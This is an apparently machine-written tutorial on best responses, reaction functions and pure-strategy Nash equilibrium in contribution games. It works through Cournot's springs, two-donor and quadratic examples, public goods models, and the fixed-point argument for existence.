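# Reaction functions in contribution games: best responses, fixed points and pure-strategy equilibrium

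## Contribution games and Cournot's two springs

In a contribution game, each player decides how much to put towards something, and each player's result depends on what everyone puts in. Examples include neighbours paying for a shared well and countries cutting a pollutant that drifts across borders. A player's reaction function gives the best amount for that player to contribute for every amount the others might give. An equilibrium in pure strategies is a list of contributions that satisfies every player's reaction function at once, and game theorists ask whether such a list exists. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the idea in 1838 for two owners of mineral springs selling water, and the modern treatment of voluntary contributions follows the structure of his argument.

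### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of an online economics textbook, four farmers can each pay towards a shared irrigation project. The water benefits all four, whoever paid for it. The payoffs for one of the farmers, Kim, are as follows, in dollars.

| Other farmers who pay | Kim pays | Kim does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
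| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 |

The numbers fit a simple rule. Paying costs a farmer 10, and every payment, Kim's own included, is worth 8 to Kim.

The farmers are the *players*. Each has a set of available *actions*, which here are to pay or not to pay. In most contribution games the action is an amount, zero or more, called the player's *contribution*. A *payoff* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a player. It depends on every player's action, so Kim's payoff depends on what her neighbours do as well as on what she does. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, points out that in the basic theory these numbers need only rank the outcomes correctly, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2.

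The players choose *simultaneously*, meaning that no player knows the others' choices when making her own. The farmers could post sealed envelopes on four different days and their choices would still be simultaneous. Each player also chooses only once and cannot revise her choice after the envelopes are opened.

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice, such as paying 10 dollars. A *mixed strategy* leaves the choice to chance, with probabilities that the player sets, such as paying with probability one third. Some games have no equilibrium without mixing. In Matching Pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, one of them wishes she had shown the other side. It is odd to assume that donors choose their donations by lottery, which is one good reason to ask when contribution games have an equilibrium in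 pure strategies alone.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the others' actions. If two other farmers pay, Kim gets 14 by paying and 16 by keeping her money, so her best response is to keep it. Keeping it is her best response in every row of the table. Game theorists call an action *dominant* if it is best whatever the others do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the rest. John Nash introduced the idea as a graduate student at Princeton around 1950. In symbols, write a* for the list, a*ᵢ for player i's part of it and a*₋ᵢ for everybody else's part. The list is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ that i could take,

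uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is i's payoff. In the irrigation game the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody pays and everybody gets 0. All four would get 22 if all four paid, but from there Kim could move to 24 by dropping out, and so could each of the others.

Osborne separates this definition into two assumptions, that each player does what is best given her belief about the others and that every player's belief is correct. The second is more demanding. He justifies it by supposing that players have met the same situation many times, against ever-changing partners, and have learned what people in the other roles do. Four farmers who share one valley for thirty years do not fit this account well, because each can remember what a particular neighbour did last season. Osborne leaves it to judgment whether the concept suits a given case.

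Kim's best response is the same whatever the others do, so her reaction function is constant. When players choose how much to contribute, the best amount usually depends on what the others do.

### Two springs, two curves

Cournot opens his chapter on the competition of producers, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, by complaining that everyone has only a vague idea of what competition does. Economists have failed to improve on it, he writes, because they will not use symbols. He then imagines two proprietors who each own a spring. The springs produce water of identical quality for the same market, so both owners sell at a single price p. Total sales D = D₁ + D₂ depend on p, where D₁ and D₂ are the first and second owners' sales. Cournot leaves out costs at first, so the owners' incomes are pD₁ and pD₂, and each owner tries to maximize his own.

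Cournot adds that each owner does so independently, and he stresses the word. In the French original, *Recherches sur les principes mathématiques de la théorie des richesses*, the phrase is "chacun de son côté" ("each on his own side"). If the owners made an agreement, buyers would face the same price as under a monopoly.

Since the owners will be choosing quantities, Cournot turns the demand relation around and writes the price as a function of total sales, p = f(D). The two incomes become

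D₁ × f(D₁ + D₂) and D₂ × f(D₁ + D₂).

Both quantities appear in both expressions. Owner 1 cannot set D₂. All he can do, once owner 2 has settled on a D₂, is choose the D₁ that is best for himself. At that best point a slightly larger or smaller D₁ makes no difference to his income, so the derivative of his income with respect to D₁, with D₂ held constant, is zero. The same goes for owner 2, and the two conditions for a maximum are

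(1) f(D₁ + D₂) + D₁ f′(D₁ + D₂) = 0

(2) f(D₁ + D₂) + D₂ f′(D₁ + D₂) = 0.

The first term in each line is the price that one more unit of water brings in. The second is negative because f′, the slope of the demand curve, is negative, so the extra unit lowers the price the owner gets for every unit he was already selling. He expands output until the gain and the loss balance. Owner 1 ignores the lower price's effect on owner 2, whose sales do not appear in the second term of line (1).

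Equation (1) gives the best D₁ for every possible D₂, so Cournot can draw it as a curve in a diagram with D₁ on one axis and D₂ on the other. Equation (2) gives a second curve in the same diagram. Suppose owner 1 picks some quantity. Owner 2's best answer lies on the second curve. Given that answer, owner 1's original quantity is usually no longer his best, so he moves to the first curve, and owner 2 then has reason to change his quantity too. Each quantity is the best answer to the other only where the two curves cross, so only there does neither owner have reason to change. Cournot also held that the owners would return to the crossing point after a disturbance, which needs a separate argument. He labelled the curves only with letters, but he described the owners' successive moves as "une suite de réactions", a series of reactions, and economists now call the curves reaction functions.

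Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, works an example with a straight-line demand curve. The price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. Take the 30 off the price and the same figures describe two costless springs with p = 90 − D. Owner 1's income is then

D₁ × (90 − D₁ − D₂),

and setting the derivative to zero gives 90 − 2D₁ − D₂ = 0, or D₁ = (90 − D₂)/2. Owner 2's rule is the mirror image, D₂ = (90 − D₁)/2.

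Suppose owner 1 starts at 45, the quantity he would sell if he had the market to himself. Owner 2's best reply is 22.5. Against 22.5 owner 1 does best to sell 33.75, and against 33.75 owner 2 does best to sell 28.125. In each of these pairs, one owner would still gain by changing his quantity. Solving the two rules together gives D₁ = D₂ = 30, a price of 30, and an income of 900 for each owner. Against a rival who sells 30, the best quantity is (90 − 30)/2 = 30, so neither owner gains by changing his quantity.

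The two owners could do better together. If they sold 45 between them, the price would be 45 and each would earn 1,012.50. Cournot argues that they do not stop there because one owner can profit for a while by departing from the arrangement. If owner 1 keeps to his share of 22.5, owner 2's best reply is 33.75. The price drops to 33.75, owner 2 earns about 1,139, and owner 1 earns about 759. In Cournot's view, only a formal engagement could hold the two at the joint optimum.

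Cournot calls owner 2's move a mistake, since owner 1 will soon respond and both will end up worse off. In the modern theory, each owner chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so owner 1 cannot respond and selling 33.75 is owner 2's best response to 22.5. Osborne remarks that Cournot's analysis differs slightly from the modern one. The most visible difference is the succession of moves and counter-moves, but the equations are the same under both readings.

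Cournot extends the analysis to any number n of owners and finds that the price falls toward zero as n grows. With the demand curve above, the price is 90/(n + 1).

### From selling water to giving money

Much of this analysis still applies when players choose gifts to a common fund instead of quantities of water, because each payoff still depends on the player's own amount and the amounts the others choose. *Joint Production Games and Share Functions* places Cournot's sellers and the providers of a public good (a good whose total supply benefits everybody, whoever paid for it) in a single class of games, in which a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and the sum of everyone's choices. A spring owner with twenty rivals therefore needs to know only how much they sell in total, and a donor among twenty others needs to know only how much they give in total.

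The two games differ in the sign of the effect that one player's choice has on the others. Every unit that one spring owner sells lowers the price and hurts the other owner, while every payment by another farmer is worth 8 dollars to Kim. So when players choose independently, the owners sell too much for their own good and the farmers pay too little. The owners together sell 60 when 45 would suit them both better, and the farmers pay nothing when all four would gain if they all paid. Buyers of water benefit from the owners' failure to agree, because they get it at 30 rather than 45. The procedure for finding the equilibrium is the same in both games. One finds each player's best amount with the others' amounts held fixed, then looks for a list in which every player's amount is best given the rest.

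Both curves in the springs example slope downwards because the more one owner sells, the less the other wants to sell. Cournot knew that reaction curves do not always fall. His chapter IX concerns two monopolists, one of copper and one of zinc, under the invented assumption that the two metals are used only to make brass. Each seller sets a price, and the price of brass is the cost of the two metals in it. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, traces what competition lawyers call the Cournot effect to this chapter. A seller who lowers the price of copper also increases the sales of zinc, but ignores that benefit when setting the price alone.

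Suppose that a unit of brass takes one unit of each metal and that brass sales are 90 minus the price of brass. The copper seller's best price is then (90 − p₂)/2, where p₂ is the price of zinc. The equations are the same as for the springs, with prices in place of quantities. Each metal sells at 30 and brass costs 60, whereas a single owner of both metals would charge 45. A merger would therefore help both the sellers and the buyers of brass. In this respect chapter IX is closer to a contribution game than chapter VII is, because each seller benefits the other by keeping its own price down, but neither keeps it low enough.

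With straight-line demand, the copper seller's best price falls as the price of zinc rises. Cournot shows that it can rise with other demand curves, and he draws a figure for each case. In one of his examples, brass sales equal a/(b + p²), where p is the price of brass and a and b are constants. With one unit of each metal again, the copper seller's best price is the square root of b + p₂², which rises with the price of zinc, p₂. The two curves in that example both rise and never meet, so there is no equilibrium. Cournot thought such cases had no application to actual events and did not pursue them. Later theorists gave much more attention to when the curves must meet.

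### What "reciprocal" can mean

People often describe contributions as reciprocal. In the plainest sense, this means only that the players' payoffs depend on one another's choices, so each player's best amount depends on what the others do. The spring owners are in this position even if neither feels anything about the other.

Reciprocity can also be a motive. Kim might pay to return the kindness of neighbours who have paid, even though paying leaves her 2 dollars poorer. This motive changes her goal, and so changes her best response.

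The term "reaction function" can also mean a rule of response that a player commits to in advance, whether or not it is her best response. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) uses the term this way, and there an outcome is possible only if every player's action follows her own rule, given the actions of the rest. For example, Kim might sign a contract to pay ten dollars if, and only if, the other three players pay. When they do, her best response is to keep her ten dollars, but the contract obliges her to pay.

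The analysis has to start with how players' payoffs depend on each other's choices. Without the ordinary best response, we couldn't say how a motive changes a player's behavior or what a player gives up by signing a contract.

### Two games to work with

Two small games are enough to carry most of the theory. In the *two-donor game* each donor has an income of 12, gives some of it to a common fund and keeps the rest. Write x for a donor's own gift and y for the other's. The donor's payoff is

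(12 − x) × (x + y),

which is the money kept, multiplied by the total in the fund. A donor who gives everything away gets nothing, however full the fund is, and a donor facing an empty fund gets nothing either, so some of each is better than all of one. If one donor gives 2 and the other gives 4, the fund holds 6. The smaller giver's payoff is 10 × 6 = 60 and the larger giver's is 8 × 6 = 48. Osborne sets his readers a close relative of this game, in which the payoff has two extra terms, the player's own wealth and the other player's gift. The player controls neither, so they do not affect how much it is best to give. With more than two donors, y stands for the sum of all the other gifts.

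In the *quadratic game* there is no fixed income, and a player who contributes x while the other contributes y gets

2x + cxy − x²/2 + y.

A player's own contribution x brings in 2 per unit and has a cost of x²/2, which rises at an increasing rate. The last term is the benefit the player gets from the other's contribution, whatever the player contributes. In the middle term, the number c determines how each player's contribution affects the return on the other's. When c is positive, each contribution makes the other more productive, as when two people carry a heavy table. Osborne has a similar example, in which two people put effort into a relationship and each one's effort raises the return on the other's. When c is negative, the contributions interfere with or duplicate each other.

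When x = 2 and y = 4, the payoff is 10 if c = 1/2, 6 if c = 0, and 4 if c = −1/4. One more unit from the other player adds 1 + cx to the payoff, so a larger contribution by the other player always helps if c is zero or positive. If c is negative, it helps only while x is below 1/|c|, which is 4 when c = −1/4.

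## How a reaction function is derived

Deriving a reaction function in a contribution game starts as it did for Cournot's curves, by holding the others' contributions fixed and setting the derivative of the player's own payoff to zero. The payoff must be at a maximum there, since the derivative is also zero at a minimum. The contribution must also lie between zero and the player's income. These limits matter more for gifts than they did in Cournot's spring-water example, because many people do best by giving nothing.

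### The quadratic game

In the quadratic game, a player who contributes x while the other contributes y gets 2x + cxy − x²/2 + y. Hold y fixed and differentiate with respect to x:

2 + cy − x.

The player's *marginal payoff*, 2 + cy − x, is the gain from contributing slightly more. Here 2 + cy is the return on another unit and x is its cost. The player gains by contributing more while the marginal payoff is positive, and by contributing less once it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the *first-order condition*, x = 2 + cy.

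Differentiating again with respect to x gives −1 for all x and y. The marginal payoff therefore falls steadily as x rises, and the payoff has a single peak where the marginal payoff crosses zero. If the cost term were +x²/2, the marginal payoff would rise with x, and a point with a zero derivative would be the player's worst choice. Payoffs with two peaks are harder to deal with because a small change in y can make the best response jump from one peak to the other.

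A contribution cannot be negative. When c = 1/4, the formula 2 + y/4 never falls below 2, so the limit is irrelevant. When c = −1/2, the formula 2 − y/2 reaches zero at y = 4 and is negative after that. If the other player contributes 6, the marginal payoff is −1 − x, so even the smallest contribution loses money and the best response is zero. The whole reaction function is

b(y) = 2 + cy, or 0 if that is negative.

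For example, when c = −1/2 and y = 2, the best response is to contribute 1, which gives a payoff of 2.5. Contributing 0 or 2 gives a payoff of only 2.

### The two-donor game

A donor in the two-donor game gets (12 − x) × (x + y). The derivative with respect to x is

(12 − x) − (x + y).

The donor's payoff is the money she keeps times the total in the fund, (12 − x)(x + y). An extra unit in the fund is therefore worth 12 − x to her, and an extra unit kept is worth x + y. She does best when the two are equal, which means she keeps as much as the fund holds. Solving 12 − x = x + y gives x = 6 − y/2, which is a maximum because the second derivative of the payoff is −2.

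When one donor gave 2 and the other gave 4, their payoffs were 60 and 48. The smaller giver's best response to 4 was 6 − 4/2 = 4, which would have raised her payoff to 8 × 8 = 64. Giving 3 or 5 would have given her a payoff of 63. The larger giver's best response to 2 was 6 − 2/2 = 5, for a payoff of 49.

The upper limit on gifts never matters here, because the formula never calls for more than 6. The lower limit does matter once there are more than two donors. Suppose the others together give 20. A donor who gives nothing gets 12 × 20 = 240, and one who gives 1 gets 11 × 21 = 231. The derivative at x = 0 is −8, so she would like to go lower but can't. At the edge of the range, then, the derivative need not be zero at the best choice. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* allow for this by writing the first-order condition as an inequality. At the best choice, a unit of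 money kept is worth at least as much as a unit given, and the two are worth the same if the gift is positive. In the two-donor game, this means that x + y ≥ 12 − x, with equality if x is above zero. The reaction function is

b(y) = 6 − y/2, or 0 if that is negative.

The same payoff describes a different kind of fundraising. Barbieri and Malueg (2014) discuss it in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, drawing on earlier work by Nitzan and Romano. Suppose the donors are funding a single project worth 12 to each of them. Nobody knows what it will cost, and the organisers will return every gift if the total falls short. A donor who gives x gains 12 − x if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise. If the cost is equally likely to be any amount up to some ceiling that the gifts never exceed, the chance of success is proportional to the total given. Her expected payoff is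 then proportional to (12 − x) × (x + y), so her reaction function is the one above.

### The slope

The two reaction functions have slopes of c and −1/2. A general formula for the slope is useful when the reaction function itself is hard to write down.

Write u for the payoff. At a best response above zero, the marginal payoff ∂u/∂x is zero, and it has to stay at zero as y changes and the player adjusts. An extra unit of y changes the marginal payoff directly by ∂²u/∂x∂y. This is the *cross derivative*, which measures how much one more unit from the other player changes the gain from one more unit of one's own. The player's own adjustment, b′ units of x, changes the marginal payoff by b′ times the own second derivative, ∂²u/∂x². The two changes must cancel, so

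b′(y) = −(∂²u/∂x∂y) / (∂²u/∂x²).

In the quadratic game, the cross derivative is c and the own second derivative is −1, so the slope is c. In the two-donor game, these derivatives are −1 and −2, so the slope is −1/2. If the other donor gives one more unit, a donor's marginal payoff drops by 1. Cutting her own gift raises it by 2 per unit, so she needs to cut only half a unit to bring it back to zero.

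The own second derivative is negative at such a peak, so the slope of the reaction function has the same sign as the cross derivative. Suppose a player is at her optimum and others contribute more. If the cross derivative is positive, another unit would now raise her payoff, so she contributes more. If it is negative, her last unit is no longer worthwhile, so she contributes less. The own second derivative affects only how much her contribution changes.

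Contributions are *strategic complements* if a player's best response rises when the others give more, and *strategic substitutes* if it falls. In the quadratic game with c = 1/4, they are complements, and the best response rises from 2 to 3 as the other player's contribution goes from 0 to 4. With c = −1/2, they are substitutes, and the same change lowers the best response from 2 to 0. If the other player gives more than 4, the best response stays at 0, because the slope formula applies only where the best response lies inside its limits.

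Milgrom and Roberts, who later studied games of this kind in general, credit the term "strategic complements" to Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer. In an early version of their work, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), the three economists distinguished cases by whether a firm's more aggressive play raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profits. They also warned against guessing the answer from the kind of competition, because either case can arise whether rivals choose quantities or prices.

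In Cournot's example, copper and zinc are complements in the ordinary sense because brass is made from both, but with straight-line demand their prices are strategic substitutes.

The players can also respond to each other in opposite directions, according to lecture notes from Princeton University. If one player in the quadratic game has c = 1/4 and the other has c = −1/2, the first gives more when the second gives more, but the second gives less when the first gives more.

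### The benefit that drops out

The last term of the quadratic payoff, + y, does not affect the reaction function. It does not depend on x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero. The reaction function would still be 2 + cy if the term were 5y or −3y, or if it were missing.

The term greatly affects how well the players do. We can compare three versions of the payoff with c = 0, where each player's best contribution is 2 whatever the other does.

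| Last term | Best contribution | Payoff to each if both contribute 2 | Equal contribution that pays both most | Payoff to each at that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + y | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| − y | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The players contribute the same amounts in all three versions. These amounts are too low for their own good if the last term is + y, too high if it is − y, and right if there is no such term.

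Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove a general result of this kind for games with a finite number of actions. They call the part of a payoff that depends only on the others' actions *nonstrategic*. Changing this part doesn't change the equilibria, because the difference in payoff between any two of a player's own actions stays the same. It can still make inefficient equilibria efficient. The same reasoning applies when players choose amounts.

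A contribution can therefore help the other player and still lead her to give less. When c = −1/2, a player who contributes less than 2 benefits when the other player gives another unit, but her best response is to reduce her own contribution.

Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, separated the two effects in a laboratory experiment. Fixed pairs of people repeatedly played a game with quadratic payoffs, choosing numbers up to 28. For some pairs, the best response rose by about 0.3 for each unit the partner added, and for others it fell by the same amount. Potters and Suetens separately varied whether a higher number helped or hurt the partner by relabelling the choices, so that a choice of 10 in one version stood for 18 in the other. This left the incentives unchanged. They also matched the equilibrium, the best joint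 outcome and the most that a player could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

Pairs cooperated significantly more when the choices were strategic complements, as Potters and Suetens had expected. If one partner is more generous than the equilibrium requires, a partner who plays a best response will match part of that generosity under complements and offset part of it under substitutes. Because the design held so much else constant, the difference in cooperation is good evidence that the sign of the reaction function's slope affects behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that people calculate best responses, and Potters and Suetens cite evidence that they often do not.

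### Giving to a public good

Each of the running games starts from one particular payoff. In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian developed a much more general model of voluntary giving, which became the standard one. In it, each person cares about what she has left for herself and the total that everybody gives. If she has income m and gives x, and the others together give y, her payoff is u(m − x, x + y) for some function u.

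The amount she keeps and the amount in the fund always add up to m + y, which Cornes and Hartley (2003) call her *full income* in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. She chooses as if she were dividing this sum between herself and the fund, but she cannot keep any of the others' gifts, so the fund must end up with at least y.

Her best gift then takes three short calculations:

1. Add the others' gifts to her income, which gives m + y.
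2. Find the total she would most like the fund to have if she had m + y to divide. Call this f(m + y).
3. Subtract what the others have already given.

The reaction function is therefore

b(y) = f(m + y) − y, or 0 if that is negative.

A donor in the two-donor game wants to split her full income evenly, so her preferred total, f(m + y), is half of 12 + y, where y is the other donor's gift. If y is 4, her full income is 16, her preferred total is 8, and she gives the remaining 4.

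A good is *normal* if people want more of it as they grow richer. Suppose that both the fund and private spending are normal, and that somebody else gives one more dollar. The donor's full income rises by a dollar, and she wants to put part of it into the fund and spend the rest on herself. Because the whole dollar is already in the fund, she can spend more on herself only by reducing her own gift. She reduces it by less than a dollar because she also wants the fund to grow.

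The slope of her reaction function is b′ = f′ − 1, where f′ is the share of an extra dollar that she would put into the fund. Cornes and Hartley call f′ her marginal propensity to contribute. It is above 0 because the fund is a normal good and below 1 because private spending is also normal, so the slope lies between −1 and 0. Gifts are strategic substitutes in this model because people who get richer want to spend more on themselves.

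The ends of that range correspond to extreme preferences. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) derives the reaction function of a person who values each dollar she keeps equally, however many she has. She wants the fund to reach a certain size and no larger, so she cuts her gift by a dollar for every dollar that others give. At the other extreme is a person who wants a fixed amount for herself and would put every extra dollar into the fund. In the table, each donor has an income of 12, k is the money she keeps, G is the total in the fund, and ln is the natural logarithm.

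| Payoff | Best gift | Gift if others give 0 | Gift if others give 4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ln G + k | 6 − y | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| k × G | 6 − y/2 | 6 | 4 | −1/2 |
| 6 ln k + G | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

All three donors give 6 when alone, so knowing what a donor gives alone doesn't help predict how she will respond to other people's gifts.

A donor gives nothing once the others provide at least the total she would choose, that is, once f(m + y) ≤ y. In the two-donor game this happens when y reaches 12. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992), in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, use one condition that covers both givers and non-givers. In equilibrium, the total is at least as large as each person's preferred total, and it equals the preferred total of everyone who gives.

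Whether a person gives also depends on her income. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the model and its successors, work out the minimum income a person needs to be a contributor when everybody has the same preferences. With the payoff of the two-donor game, a giver keeps exactly as much as the fund holds, so the minimum is the size of the fund. If the fund holds 10, a person with an income of 15 gives 5 and a person with an income of 9 gives nothing. But Cornes and Hartley describe a person who gives something however large the fund is, because her private spending levels off below her income as the fund grows.

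Because income and other people's gifts enter the reaction function only as a sum, small transfers of income between givers change neither the total given nor what each giver keeps. Suppose Ann and Beth are both giving and neither wants to change her gift. A government then takes one dollar from Ann and hands it to Beth. If Beth gives a dollar more, Ann has lost a dollar of income but gained a dollar in other people's gifts. Her full income and therefore her preferred total are unchanged, so her best choice is to give a dollar less. By the same reasoning, if Ann gives a dollar less, Beth's best choice is to give a dollar more. Faias and colleagues trace this result, known as neutrality, to a 1983 paper by Warr. It fails if the transfer is so large that Ann stops giving, or if it involves somebody who was giving nothing to begin with.

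### Straight lines and curves

Every reaction function so far has been a straight line until it reaches zero because of the payoffs used; normality alone does not guarantee this. Barbieri and Malueg set out to find which payoffs produce straight lines because linearity simplifies a donor's decision in their model, where donors don't know one another's incomes and so can't be sure what the others will give. If the first-order condition is linear in the total, a donor needs to estimate only the others' average gifts. Otherwise, she has to consider the whole range of amounts they might give.

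They show that the first-order condition is linear in the total exactly when the payoff can be written as

H(k) + K(k) × G + v(k + G),

where H, K and v are functions of one variable. The last of these, v, has no effect on the best gift. The sum k + G is the donor's full income, which she cannot change, so v(k + G) drops out for the same reason as the + y in the quadratic game.

Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives G = Q(k), where Q(k) = (K(k) − H′(k)) / K′(k). The reaction function is a straight line if Q is. For a payoff of kᵃ × G, Q(k) is k/a, and a donor with an income of 12 gives (12 − ay)/(1 + a). The two-donor game is the case a = 1. If a is 1/2, the donor cares less about the money she keeps and gives 8 − y/3.

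Payoffs that are quadratic in k and G also give straight-line reaction functions. Barbieri and Malueg note that a quadratic can approximate any smooth payoff near a given point, so a straight line often approximates a curved reaction function reasonably well over a short range. The payoff √k + kG, for example, gives Q(k) = k − 1/(2√k), so the reaction function bends slightly.

The bend changes the average gift only slightly in the examples that Barbieri and Malueg calculate. Two donors with payoffs of the form kᵇ + kᵃG each have an income of 1.5 for certain, and each gives 0.5. Barbieri and Malueg then make each income equally likely to be 1 or 2. The average gift remains 0.5 when a = b = 1/2, which makes the function straight. It falls to 0.4985 when a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, and rises to 0.5017 when a = 1/4 and b = 3/4.

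### The linear game of the laboratory

Barbieri and Malueg's list of payoffs with a linear first-order condition includes one that is simpler than any of these, a fixed amount for each unit kept plus a fixed amount for each unit in the fund. Experimenters have used this payoff more than any other to study giving. Each member of a group receives the same sum, say 12, and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot then pays β to every member, whoever put it there, so a member's payoff is

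(12 − x) + β(x + y).

The derivative of a member's payoff with respect to x is β − 1, which depends on neither x nor y. If β is less than 1, each unit she contributes lowers her payoff by 1 − β, however much she and the others give, so her best response is to give nothing. The slope formula gives 0/0 because the cross derivative and the own second derivative are both zero. The lower bound of zero on contributions determines her best response instead, and the reaction function is a flat line at zero. If β were greater than 1, the function would be flat at 12. If β were exactly 1, all contributions would be equally good.

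Kim's irrigation project has the same structure, with β = 0.8. If four people have 12 each, each of them gets 12 when nobody gives and 38.40 when everybody gives everything. A person who keeps her 12 while the other three give everything gets 40.80.

The flat reaction function makes the linear game useful to experimenters. No guess about the others makes a positive gift the best choice for somebody who cares only about her own earnings. If people give anyway, or give more when others do, they are either making a mistake or pursuing something besides the money. In the two-donor game, a person who gives 4 may be responding best to a guess that the other will give 4, and an observer who can't see the guess can't tell whether she is.

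## Equilibrium as a fixed point, and when continuity guarantees one

In the two-donor game, two gifts of 4 are an equilibrium because 4 is the best response to 4, but two gifts of 5 are not, because the best response to 5 is 3.5. Nobody can test every pair this way, so game theorists combine the reaction functions into a single function and look for the lists of contributions it leaves unchanged.

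### One function for all the players

Start with any list of contributions x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each player. Replace every entry at the same moment with that player's best response to the other entries. The result is a new list, and the function that turns the old list into the new one is

B(x) = (b₁(x₋₁), …, bₙ(x₋ₙ)),

where x₋ᵢ is the list without player i's entry. In the two-donor game, B turns (2, 4) into (4, 5) and (5, 5) into (3.5, 3.5). It turns (4, 4) into (4, 4), so (4, 4) is a *fixed point* of B.

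The fixed points of B are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and the proof takes one step in each direction.

- Suppose B(x*) = x*. Then each x*ᵢ equals bᵢ(x*₋ᵢ), which means that no other contribution pays player i more against x*₋ᵢ. Since this holds for every player, x* is an equilibrium.
- Suppose x* is an equilibrium. Then each x*ᵢ is a best response to x*₋ᵢ. If player i has only one best response, it must be bᵢ(x*₋ᵢ), so B leaves every entry of x* unchanged.

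When several contributions tie for best, bᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is a set, and a fixed point is a list in which every player's contribution belongs to that player's set. The proof is the same. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined equilibrium in this form. In his terms, one list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself.

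The restatement adds nothing about how people behave. It is useful because mathematicians have theorems about when a function has a fixed point.

### Solving the two games

A fixed point of the two-donor game must satisfy x = 6 − y/2 and y = 6 − x/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 3 + x/4, so x = 4 and y = 4. The fund holds 8 and each donor's payoff is 8 × 8 = 64.

The donors could do better together. If G is the total in the fund, their payoffs add up to

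(12 − x)G + (12 − y)G = (24 − G)G,

which depends only on the total and is highest when G = 12. Contributions are *efficient* if they make this sum as large as possible. If each donor gives 6, each gets 6 × 12 = 72. But a donor who expects the other to give 6 does best to give 3, for a payoff of 9 × 9 = 81, which leaves the other with 6 × 9 = 54.

In the quadratic game, the equations are x = 2 + cy and y = 2 + cx. If c ≠ −1, subtracting one from the other gives x = y, so x = 2/(1 − c). When both players contribute the same amount x, each gets 3x − (1/2 − c)x². If c < 1/2, this payoff is highest at x = 3/(1 − 2c).

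| Game | Equilibrium contribution | Payoff to each | Efficient contribution | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-donor | 4 | 64 | 6 | 72 |
| Quadratic, c = −1/2 | 4/3 | 2.22 | 3/2 | 2.25 |
| Quadratic, c = 1/4 | 8/3 | 6.22 | 6 | 9 |

### Why the fixed point falls short

At an equilibrium where both players contribute something, each player's own marginal payoff is zero, so a slightly larger contribution would cost the player almost exactly what it brought back. This calculation leaves out the other player's gain, which can be large. At the equilibrium of the two-donor game, one more unit from either donor is worth 8 to the other.

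If both players raise their contributions by the same small amount, each loses almost nothing from her own increase, because her marginal payoff is zero at the equilibrium, and each gains from the other's. Both are better off, so the equilibrium cannot be efficient. For example, if both donors give 4.1 instead of 4, each gets 7.9 × 8.2 = 64.78 instead of 64. The same argument applies to any smooth payoff that increases with other people's contributions.

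The argument is slightly different for players at the lower limit, because their marginal payoff may be negative. When Kim pays for the irrigation project, she loses 2 dollars and her three neighbours gain 24 dollars in total, so all four gain if all of them pay.

In the quadratic game, the efficient contribution is only an eighth above the equilibrium when c = −1/2, but more than twice as high when c = 1/4. One reason is that, at the equilibrium, an extra unit from one player is worth 1/3 to the other when c = −1/2 and 5/3 when c = 1/4. Another is that a joint increase changes the return on both players' contributions. It raises both returns when c is positive, which makes a further joint increase worthwhile, and lowers them when c is negative, so the gains soon run out.

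The shortfall grows with the number of donors. If the two-donor game is extended to n donors, an equilibrium in which each gives x requires x = 6 − (n − 1)x/2, so x = 12/(n + 1) and the fund stays below 12 for any n. The efficient gift is still 6 each. Two donors put 8 into the fund when 12 would be efficient, five put in 10 instead of 30, and eleven put in 11 instead of 66. With eleven donors, each gets 121 instead of 396.

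### From continuous payoffs to a fixed point

Algebra was enough for these games because their reaction functions are straight lines. Most payoffs do not give reaction functions that anyone can solve by hand, and some reaction functions have no common solution at all. A general existence theorem starts from the payoffs and concludes that a fixed point exists, without finding it. The simplest version for contribution games has three premises:

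1. Each player chooses from a closed, bounded interval, such as every amount from 0 to her income.
2. Payoffs are continuous, so a small enough change in anyone's contribution changes each payoff only slightly.
3. Each player's payoff has a single peak in her own contribution, whatever the others give.

A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum, so each player has a best response to anything the others do. Because her payoff has a single peak, that best response is unique, and bᵢ is an ordinary function. The next step is to show that it is continuous.

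Suppose that the others' contributions y approach y*, but the player's best responses do not approach b(y*). Because her choices are bounded, some of these responses must cluster around another amount, z. Each response gives her at least as high a payoff as any alternative x would against the same contributions. Payoffs are continuous, so in the limit the same is true of z against y*, which makes z a best response to y*. But b(y*) is the only best response to y*, so z must equal b(y*), which is a contradiction.

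The reaction functions are thus all continuous, and so is the combined function B, which maps every list of feasible contributions to a feasible list.

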